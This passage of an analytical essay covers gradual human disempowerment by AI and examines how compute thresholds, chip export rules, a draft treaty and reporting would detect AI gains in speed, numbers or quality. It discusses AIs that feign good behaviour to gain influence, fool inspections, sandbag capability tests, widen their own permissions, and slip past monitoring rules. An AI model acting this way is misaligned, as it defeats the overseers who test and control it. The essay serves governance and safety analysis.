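These forecasts moved from the late 2020s to the early 2030s and most of the way back in nineteen months, and they may move again. The biggest single reason for the latest revision was METR's report on one company, but Google DeepMind had found no significant speedup a month earlier. The revisions mostly concern AI that does research or office work. The Irish Examiner noted that the December update gave no new date for the end of humanity, which in the scenario cannot happen until the factories are built.

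## Gradual disempowerment: loss of influence without superintelligence

The AIs in *AI 2027* spend years earning the trust of governments so that people will give them factories and weapons. People might hand over nearly as much to AIs that aren't trying to get it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence through ordinary competition, even if no AI ever seized anything. Companies, governments and individuals would adopt AI because it did a job better or more cheaply than a person, and after enough of these decisions, institutions would no longer need people.

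### Why institutions serve people

According to Kulveit and colleagues, people keep economies, states and cultures working in their interests in two ways. They make explicit choices, for example when they vote or shop. They are also indispensable, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. It is hard to notice how much depends on this need for people, since every society so far has had it.

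Companies have to pay their workers, and what workers buy with their wages determines much of what other companies produce. If AI does the work, that money goes to the AI's owners instead, and companies turn to customers who still have money. People put out of work by earlier machines could usually learn to do something the machines couldn't, but a general AI might learn the new job before they do.

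States depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general strike can bring a country to a halt, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used automated police would be less vulnerable to strikes and refusals, even if it still held elections.

Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. An idea that ruins everyone who believes it tends to disappear with them, but it could survive if AIs wrote most of what people read and talked to one another. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson is mostly critical of the paper but agrees with it on this point.

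People can try to use one system to protect another, for example by voting for laws that keep them in work, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising against such laws. A government that taxes those profits has its own reason to listen to the companies. If the public also comes to see human workers as slow and unreliable, few politicians will defend them.

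People could lose their influence in this way and still live comfortably. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), they could also keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The British monarch, for example, still approves every law but last refused one in 1708.

### Cheap, plentiful and good enough

Gradual disempowerment continues even if the AIs think no better than good human experts, because an AI can replace an expert while being a good deal worse than one. Chin lists the competence this kind of risk requires as "variable".

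Let w be what a company pays a person to do a task, c the price of one attempt by an AI, v the cost of checking the attempt, and p the chance that it is acceptable. If the company retries after each failure, the AI is cheaper when

(c + v) / p < w

Suppose a person costs $40 per task, an AI costs $2 per attempt, a human checker costs $10 per attempt, and 60% of the AI's attempts are acceptable. Each finished task then costs $20 with the AI, half the person's cost, even though four in ten attempts fail. Most of that $20 pays for the checker, so the checker is the obvious person to replace next. If a second AI checks equally well for $1 per attempt, the cost falls to $5 per task and no person is involved.

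Genewein and colleagues expect something similar on a large scale, which they call cognitive industrialization. Work that today's AI can do would become a standard commodity available from many suppliers, even if the best models stopped improving. If the trends of the past decade held for another, the computing power available, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow ten-billion-fold. Where one copy of a model can run today, more copies than there are people could run then. Tasks that still needed a person would become bottlenecks. The people doing them would have a lot of bargaining power, and their employers would have a strong reason to automate those tasks next.

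Gradual disempowerment requires many AI copies, since a handful can't replace a workforce. About 240 million copies running nonstop would work as many hours as a billion people working forty hours a week. Epoch AI's lower estimate is that the world's Blackwell chips could run 50 million copies. Even from that starting point, the expected growth in capacity would yield enough copies to replace a billion desk workers within a year and a half, provided the model could do their jobs. But together the copies would do no more work than the people they replaced.

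*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a version of the argument that does assume superintelligence. In this version, even if every AI faithfully serves its user and developer, people keep granting AIs more power until the AIs control the future, and humanity probably does not survive for long. Superintelligence makes this outcome more likely, but even without it, people would have the same reasons to begin handing over decisions.

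### How far the replacement has gone

AI can already take over large pieces of skilled work. Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026. In one, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, AI found nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes without human help.

These are still tasks rather than whole jobs. At Google DeepMind, people contributed to about 88% of code changes in October 2026. Programming at an AI company is probably among the jobs where AI has replaced people the most, so most employers are likely to need people at least as much. But the figure doesn't show how much each person contributed, so a company could have people contribute to 88% of its changes while employing far fewer of them.

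*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. It also distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by one. Someone who takes an AI's advice about a tax form has lost little, unless the advice gives them a false picture of their situation or leads them to act against their own values. The evidence from 2026 is therefore much stronger for the claim that AI can replace a great deal of human work than for the claim that institutions have begun to stop needing people.

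### Decisions that people are too slow to make

AI doesn't need to be fast to replace workers. An AI that thought at human speed could replace an accountant if it cost less. Speed is a separate reason to remove people, and it would apply even if they worked for free.

Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets its AIs make every decision and grows by 3% a month, while the other waits for a manager's approval and grows by 2%. After ten years, the first company is more than three times as large as the second. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to become too slow for markets and cultures that AI has sped up. They cite an argument by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that companies will compete to operate quickly. If all AIs thought at human pace, a manager could follow each decision as the AI made it, and the pressure to remove human oversight would mostly disappear.

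Machines can be too fast for people without being intelligent. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped American share prices fall by about 9% and then recover most of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. Within weeks, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading of individual shares. They could do so because they had authority over all the exchanges involved, whereas no regulator has that authority over companies or armies in rival countries.

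People can also govern fast systems by setting rules in advance. Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 5* that companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company can only influence that reaction through procedures it wrote months earlier. A parliament could similarly set limits for AIs that act in milliseconds. This works as long as the situations the AIs face don't change much faster than parliament can revise the limits.

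### Many AIs without a common plan

The AIs in this argument belong to different owners and have no shared aim. They could still count as a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition depends on joint performance and does not require a shared plan. His MegaEarth qualifies even though its inhabitants communicate and organise by the same means as we do. A large enough AI economy might qualify too.

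But people could lose their influence long before that. Suppose companies replaced every worker with an AI that did the same work at half the cost. The economy would produce no more than before, so the AIs would not be a collective superintelligence. Yet people would no longer earn wages, and going on strike would have no effect.

Conspiring AIs like those Karnofsky describes can plan a surprise attack, but somebody may expose the plot. AIs without a common plan have no plot to expose, and an investigator who read all their messages would find mostly routine business. They also wouldn't band together to stop people from switching them off, although their owners might object to the shutdown. A united population of AIs that cared about people could agree to slow down, but a single company's AI could not do much by slowing down alone, because the company would lose customers to its competitors.

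### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes one scenario in which people gradually lose control to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and another in which AI systems seek influence.

In the first story, AI learns by trial and error, so it pursues goals that are easy to measure. It can test thousands of messages to find out which ones get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find out by experiment whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Police forces using such AI might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating their customers. People notice the early problems and fix them, but the world eventually becomes so complicated that they need AI to find the fixes, and this AI also pursues something easy to measure. There may never be a moment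 when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a while.

Better measurement would help in this scenario, but it would not solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that could measure its customers' happiness perfectly would still have little reason to care about people who couldn't afford its products.

In the second story, training happens to produce some AIs that want influence. They do well in training because behaving well gains them influence. Giving more power to AIs that seem nice only encourages AIs to seem nice. The AIs cooperate until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster makes it impossible for people to recover from a widespread failure. A few systems then stop behaving as intended, which disrupts others, and soon many are out of control. Generals might discover the problem when their orders have no effect. The AIs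 need no secret agreement to do this, just as depositors can start a bank run without one.

| Advantage removed | Kulveit and colleagues | Christiano's first story | Christiano's second story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Replacement continues, but people can follow decisions | Fewer trials, so it takes longer | Overseers have more time to investigate |
| Numbers | Fails | Fails, because most institutions remain in human hands | Fails, because too few systems go wrong together |
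| Quality | Continues | Mostly continues, because trial and error replaces insight | Doubtful |

The last entry is doubtful because influence-seeking AIs must outthink whatever people use to detect them. Christiano expects AIs to do much of the detecting, and notes that the detecting AIs might seek influence too. Experts can fool other experts for a while, so AIs of human ability might pass some inspections, but they would have to keep passing them in many institutions for years.

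Both stories also need time for AI to spread through society. Christiano expects that if AI improved fast enough, the result would be closer to the usual picture of a sudden takeover, with the same problems occurring inside an AI company.

### Owners and voters

Davidson's main objection is that somebody has to own the AIs. If neither people nor AIs earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned money, governments could tax that income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with power, rather than no one. He guesses that scenarios in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

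That is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose its influence, but it would not comfort most people. If a household with $60,000 in wages and $50,000 in savings earning 5% a year lost its wages, its income would fall from $62,500 to $2,500. It would then depend on whatever the owners or the government chose to give it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes corporations run by AI, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also suggests that taxes might distort AIs' behaviour less than people's, since AIs may have no desire for leisure. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote would remain as powerful if the state no longer needed the voters.

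States that live on oil revenue provide some evidence. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to a future state that lives on taxes from AI, and argues for passing such taxes before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. The paper exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi citizens are mostly not poor, but they cannot vote their government out. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

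Davidson also works out a version of the argument that he finds more convincing than he expected. People who let their AIs spend some resources on the AIs' own pointless projects get ahead of people who don't, so the practice spreads. Suppose each round of such concessions raises total output by 20% and gives the AIs a tenth of the share people still have. Each round makes people richer, and after twenty rounds they are more than four times as rich as before but control only 12% of what the economy produces.

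### An AI for every citizen

People with well-aligned AI could ask it to warn them about gradual disempowerment. Davidson argues that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would have truthful AI advisers and a strong incentive to avoid losing power themselves. They could also use AI to reach agreements with each other.

Jan Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and states would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but can sometimes outsmart them because they are still human. A cheap model would have much less chance against the best model with a huge computing budget. A company's AIs could also share information and follow one strategy, while the AIs of a million citizens would pursue different goals.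 Kulveit still thinks personal AIs would help, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering them.

One commenter suggested that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. Wealth would then give no advantage in the debate, but companies could still use stronger AIs outside it.

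Davidson also replies that, while the process unfolds over years, millions of AIs thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people could work on alignment. They would probably either solve it or be found sabotaging the work, so moderately misaligned AI might not last long enough to disempower anyone gradually. This reply relies on superintelligence, because the AIs would need large advantages in speed and numbers, and presumably would also need to think better than people. AIs that were merely cheap and competent would be less dangerous, but also less able to help with alignment.

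### Whether people could take control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes explicit that a loss of influence is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back. If the AIs have no plan to stop them, people might use that power when they become unhappy with the results.

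Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that gradual scenarios describe how each problem makes the others worse but leave out the strikes, protests, new political movements and stubbornness that could slow or reverse the process. Countries may also adopt AI at different speeds and learn from each other's mistakes. Jedlička also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause an upheaval before such AI arrives.

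Christiano expects popular demands for reform, but thinks they will mostly be badly directed because people will have only a vague idea of what has gone wrong. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Millions of AI systems, each pursuing its own simple goal, would eventually also resist large-scale attempts to fix the problem.

Giving up AI can become impractical even if no adversary stands in the way. A country could give up electricity, but no government would try, because hospitals, water pumps and banks would stop within days. Similarly, a society that had relied on AI for thirty years might have few people left who could run a tax office or a power grid. Training new ones would take years, and the society would need the AIs to keep working in the meantime.

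People could still regain their influence much more easily if the AIs thought no better than people. Investigators could understand what each system was doing, and people could relearn any job that people had once done. They could not simply relearn those jobs if AIs had rebuilt the economy in ways no human could understand. People could therefore lose their influence to AIs that lack superhuman insight, but such insight would make the loss much more likely to be permanent.

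## Compute thresholds and data centre limits: which advantage they can see

To keep their influence, people have to notice in time that AIs are becoming faster, more numerous or better at thinking. Most rules on powerful AI rely on simpler measures, such as the amount of computing used to train a model or the number of chips a customer can use. Each can reveal some of these gains and miss others completely.

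### What the rules count

A training-compute threshold places extra duties on developers when training takes more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and presumes that models above it pose a "systemic risk". California's SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage safety if they train a model with more than 10^26 operations and also meet a revenue test. At the rental prices used for the data centre, 10^25 operations cost about $5.6 million and 10^26 about $56 million.

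Export controls restrict chips rather than models. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still use them in a data centre abroad, because the US government had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley describes this large gap in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

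The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that gap. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers training and running models but exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The label therefore also covers chips that run ordinary AI, such as customer-service chatbots.

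The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Four racks of Blackwell chips, 288 in total, come just under the limit. They would need about thirteen months for a training run of 10^25 operations and about eleven years for one of 10^26. But they could run about 29,000 human-paced copies of the leading model assumed for the data centre, so the limit restricts training much more than it restricts the number of copies.

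*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt one.

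The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, from monitoring. At full load, 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car charging at home. They would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, but they could run about 600 copies of a leading model at human pace.

None of these limits directly covers a company's internal use of its own models. The EU's duties apply only once a developer puts a model on the European market, as Toby Ord notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. SB 53 does require large developers to summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Companies can also voluntarily give outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR.

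### A hundred times as many copies

Suppose an American developer has a model whose training complied with every rule. The developer runs 100,000 copies at human speed for its own research, using 1,000 Blackwell chips. One night it expands to ten million copies, using all 100,000 chips in its data centre.

The training thresholds don't apply to this change, because the developer has not trained anything. The European AI Office may consider a model's number of users when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk, but copies that work only for their owner add no users. The chip rule doesn't apply either, since the developer is American.

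A Chinese developer renting chips abroad would reach the limit at about 30,000 copies, but it could run many more copies of a weaker model. NVIDIA's estimate for gpt-oss-120b implies that four racks could run about 600,000 copies of it at human pace. According to Scher and colleagues, that model took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so it is also below both legal thresholds.

The developer might also spread its copies across several providers. Morrison Foerster explain that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and work as one system. Chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, whereas copies working on separate tasks hardly need to communicate. Ten unlinked sites just under the limit might therefore hold 290,000 copies in total without any site needing a licence.

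Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Ten million copies of an approved model would pass this check. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more invasive measures. They propose stopping training before such a model exists, so their plan would offer little protection against Karnofsky's scenario if a developer had already trained a capable enough model.

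The electricity company could notice the change if the other 99,000 chips had been idle, because demand from the racks would rise from about 2 megawatts towards 170. If those chips had been serving customers, demand would hardly change, and the first sign would be complaints from customers who had lost their service. A chip register would not show the change in either case, because the same chips would still be in the same building.

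If the developer rented the extra chips instead, the cloud provider would have a record of the customer and a bill for about $200,000 an hour, but might not know what the copies were doing. Published accounts reveal even less. For example, Epoch AI's Josh You tracks Anthropic's total spending on computing, but the total doesn't show how the company divides its chips between customers and its own agents.

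Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report something closer to this: how they allocate their computing, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. In the example, the internal agents' share of the chips would rise from 1% to 100%, and an evaluator with that access would be very unlikely to miss the change.

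Such access is useful only if evaluators can tell others what they find. METR could say whether its conclusions about Anthropic depended on evidence the company had redacted, but could not publish that evidence. A government could receive the figures confidentially, which would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on officials.

### Faster thought on the same chips

A gain in speed can be even harder to notice. The developer's original 1,000 chips can run about 21,000 Standard streams at five times human pace. If reconfigured, the same chips could run 440 Ultrafast streams at 38 times human pace. The number of chips, the rent and the training compute would stay the same, and electricity use would probably change little.

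New hardware can also make an AI faster, and outsiders have a better chance of noticing it. OpenAI's agreement to buy 750 megawatts of fast computing from Cerebras became public well before the final delivery was due. But the performance rating in the US chip rule is a poor measure of how fast a single copy can think, because it counts arithmetic, while that speed depends mostly on memory and the links between chips. A specialised chip could therefore have a lower rating than an H100 and still produce each token sooner.

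If a company sells access to the model, anyone can time its replies. Outsiders can't time models the company keeps to itself, or an internal service that runs faster than the public one. A rule requiring companies to report the fastest speed at which they run their own agents would fill this gap with little effort. None of the four kinds of rule currently requires this.

The table compares what each would reveal about five changes.

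| Change | Training thresholds | US chip rule | Draft treaty | Reporting on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred times as many copies | Nothing | Extra chips, if the customer is covered and exceeds the limit | More use of an approved model, which it allows | Internal agents use more of the chips |
| Faster copies on the same chips | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing | The change, if companies must report speeds |
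| A better model from a larger training run | The run, if it crosses the line | Extra chips, under the same conditions | The run, which it may ban | The run and the test results |
| A better model from better algorithms | Nothing, if the run stays below the line | Nothing | Forbidden research, if inspectors find it | The test results |
| Better answers from longer reasoning | Nothing | Extra chips, under the same conditions | More use of an approved model | More computing per task, if companies report it |

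### Why quality is harder to see

Training compute was a useful measure of quality while developers improved models mainly by making larger training runs. It has become less reliable as better algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given quality. If that requirement falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years and one month, and 10^24 in four years and two months. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by about as much as two ordinary years of algorithmic improvements.

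Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some had taken far fewer, and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

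A run of 10^26 operations would take a year on about 3,200 Blackwell chips. They would fill 44 racks and draw a little over five megawatts, about as much as a few thousand American homes. Inspectors could still find such a site, but it would stand out much less than the largest AI data centres.

backslashN considers this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring chips, because a secret project would need less hardware than their designers had assumed. Another participant in the discussion draws a narrower conclusion, that a pause would still be possible but could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing dangerous abilities need. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 was one of the exceptions and took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If 2026's better methods cut the requirement to a third, a rival would still need about 10^26 operations to match it.

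Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is scored on them, makes quality still harder to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

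oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 did, with a loss of about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on loss might even push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

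The public may also not know that a better model exists. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

### Ability that comes after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares pretraining to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving the employee longer to do the job. Education is mostly a one-off cost, but the employer pays for the extra hours on every task.

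Ord examined what this means for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and in the later technical report. In the report's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times as much inference. Each tenfold increase in inference is then worth a 5.6-fold increase in training, within the range of three to ten that Ord cites. The smaller model would be below both legal thresholds even though it performs like a model far above them.

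The gain takes a lot of compute, so a developer might use it for only a few important tasks. A data centre that can run ten million copies at ordinary effort could run only a thousand at 10,000 times the effort. An inspector who counted its chips could not tell whether they were running many ordinary copies or a few much more capable ones. Ord also notes that the improvement from extra inference often reaches a plateau, although companies keep finding ways to raise it.

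Developers can turn some of this temporary quality into permanent quality. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, used a neural network to search through possible continuations and choose its moves. Its developers trained the network to predict the results of the search, then used the improved network to search again. After 40 days the program had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, the final network played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055.

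Ord is unsure whether the same cycle would work for language models, since each round might improve them less than the one before. If the cycle did work, a company could make its best model far more intelligent without anyone outside the company knowing. The computation would count as training, so it could push a model over a legal threshold, but the EU's duties would begin only when the company put the model on the market.

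### Keeping thresholds as a first filter

In the February 2025 version, Ord warned that more inference would "derail" governance based on training compute thresholds. The October report says more inference "complicates" this approach, but advises against simply abandoning the thresholds. The most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute, and they also benefit from extra inference.

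Thresholds are also easy to apply. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins from the size of the model and the amount of data, so regulators can concentrate on a few models and leave everyone else alone. Capability tests can only be run once there is a model to test, and by then it may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues favour low limits because nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability.

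A compute threshold still has to cover the right models. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it had proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. That might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, since the company believes that it trains more efficiently. A threshold of 10^25 would still miss DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Repeatedly lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would eventually bring in universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues think that falling compute requirements would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well.

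Their research ban is the most direct attempt to limit quality, but it would be hard to enforce. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor them. New algorithms are harder to detect than chips, which an inspector can count without understanding them, because an algorithm might fit on a few sheets of paper. Monitoring human researchers would also be less useful if AIs did the research themselves.

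Ord suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 and adding a lower one, perhaps at 10^24, for models that have learned to make use of long reasoning. Most leading models now reason at length, so the lower threshold would soon apply to most of them. Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models, which SB 53 already does to some extent by using its thresholds to identify firms.

### Testing what a model can do

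Capability tests measure quality more directly than training compute does. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if its training compute is below the threshold. Ord points out that SB 53 does not allow this. Kaplan proposes combining several measures, including a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

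A test result depends on how much computing the testers allow. The model that solved some major mathematical problems for $1,000 or less might have solved others if given the millions of dollars that the Navier–Stokes search probably cost. The EU's code of practice for advanced models therefore requires developers to take inference into account. But nobody can test every budget, and a plateau in one test may disappear with better software around the model.

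Most tests also give a task to a single agent, so they would have revealed little about how 1,200 agents would organise themselves on a message board. Testers could run a hundred or a thousand copies together, but the test would cost that many times as much and the results would be harder to interpret.

A model might also do badly on purpose, as Sable does when it leaves the Riemann hypothesis unproved. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning or train it to do its best on the task, but these methods become less reliable as the model's advantage over the testers grows.

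### Limiting how much AI can run

A limit on total inference would cover the number of copies multiplied by their speed, which training thresholds do not cover. For example, a government could allow a developer no more than 10,000 Blackwell chips for its own agents. The developer could then run a million copies at human pace or about 4,400 streams at 38 times human pace, but not both.

A fixed limit would soon weaken, however. If the computing needed for a given ability continues to fall by three quarters each year, the same chips could do 64 times as much work at that level after three years. A limit on chips also has no effect on a plan that needs only one brilliant mind, because a single Ultrafast stream uses fewer than three chips.

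Enforcement would be difficult because inference doesn't need one large site. Ord expects know-your-customer rules, data centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective as more companies can supply the computing. A developer could also evade a limit on internal use alone by setting up a subsidiary and selling itself the service. A limit on all use would be harder to evade but would restrict everyone, including hospitals and programmers.

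### Limiting what AI can reach

Luuk argues that governments should worry less about how intelligent an AI is and more about what it can know and do. However intelligent an agent is, it cannot use a laboratory, bank account or power station without access to it. Luuk recommends giving each agent only the permissions its job requires, dividing important powers among several parties, keeping dangerous knowledge secret and requiring physical authorisation for some actions. In a sensitive system, for example, an employee might have to turn a key before an AI's instructions took effect.

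These measures work without anyone knowing which advantage an AI has. Better isolation, for example, would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder for one agent or 1,200, at any speed. Rules on access could also cover models below a training threshold.

But Luuk concedes that access limits are weaker in purely digital settings, where an AI may find a way to increase its own permissions. An AI with better reasoning might also find a way around the limits that the people who set them had not considered, or persuade someone to grant it access. Scenarios that depend on quality superintelligence are therefore the hardest to block with access limits.

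An agent that cannot spend money, change code or contact customers is also much less useful than one that can, so a company that restricts access may lose business to one that doesn't. Regulators would have to check agents' permissions in thousands of ordinary companies, most of which have no data centre to inspect.
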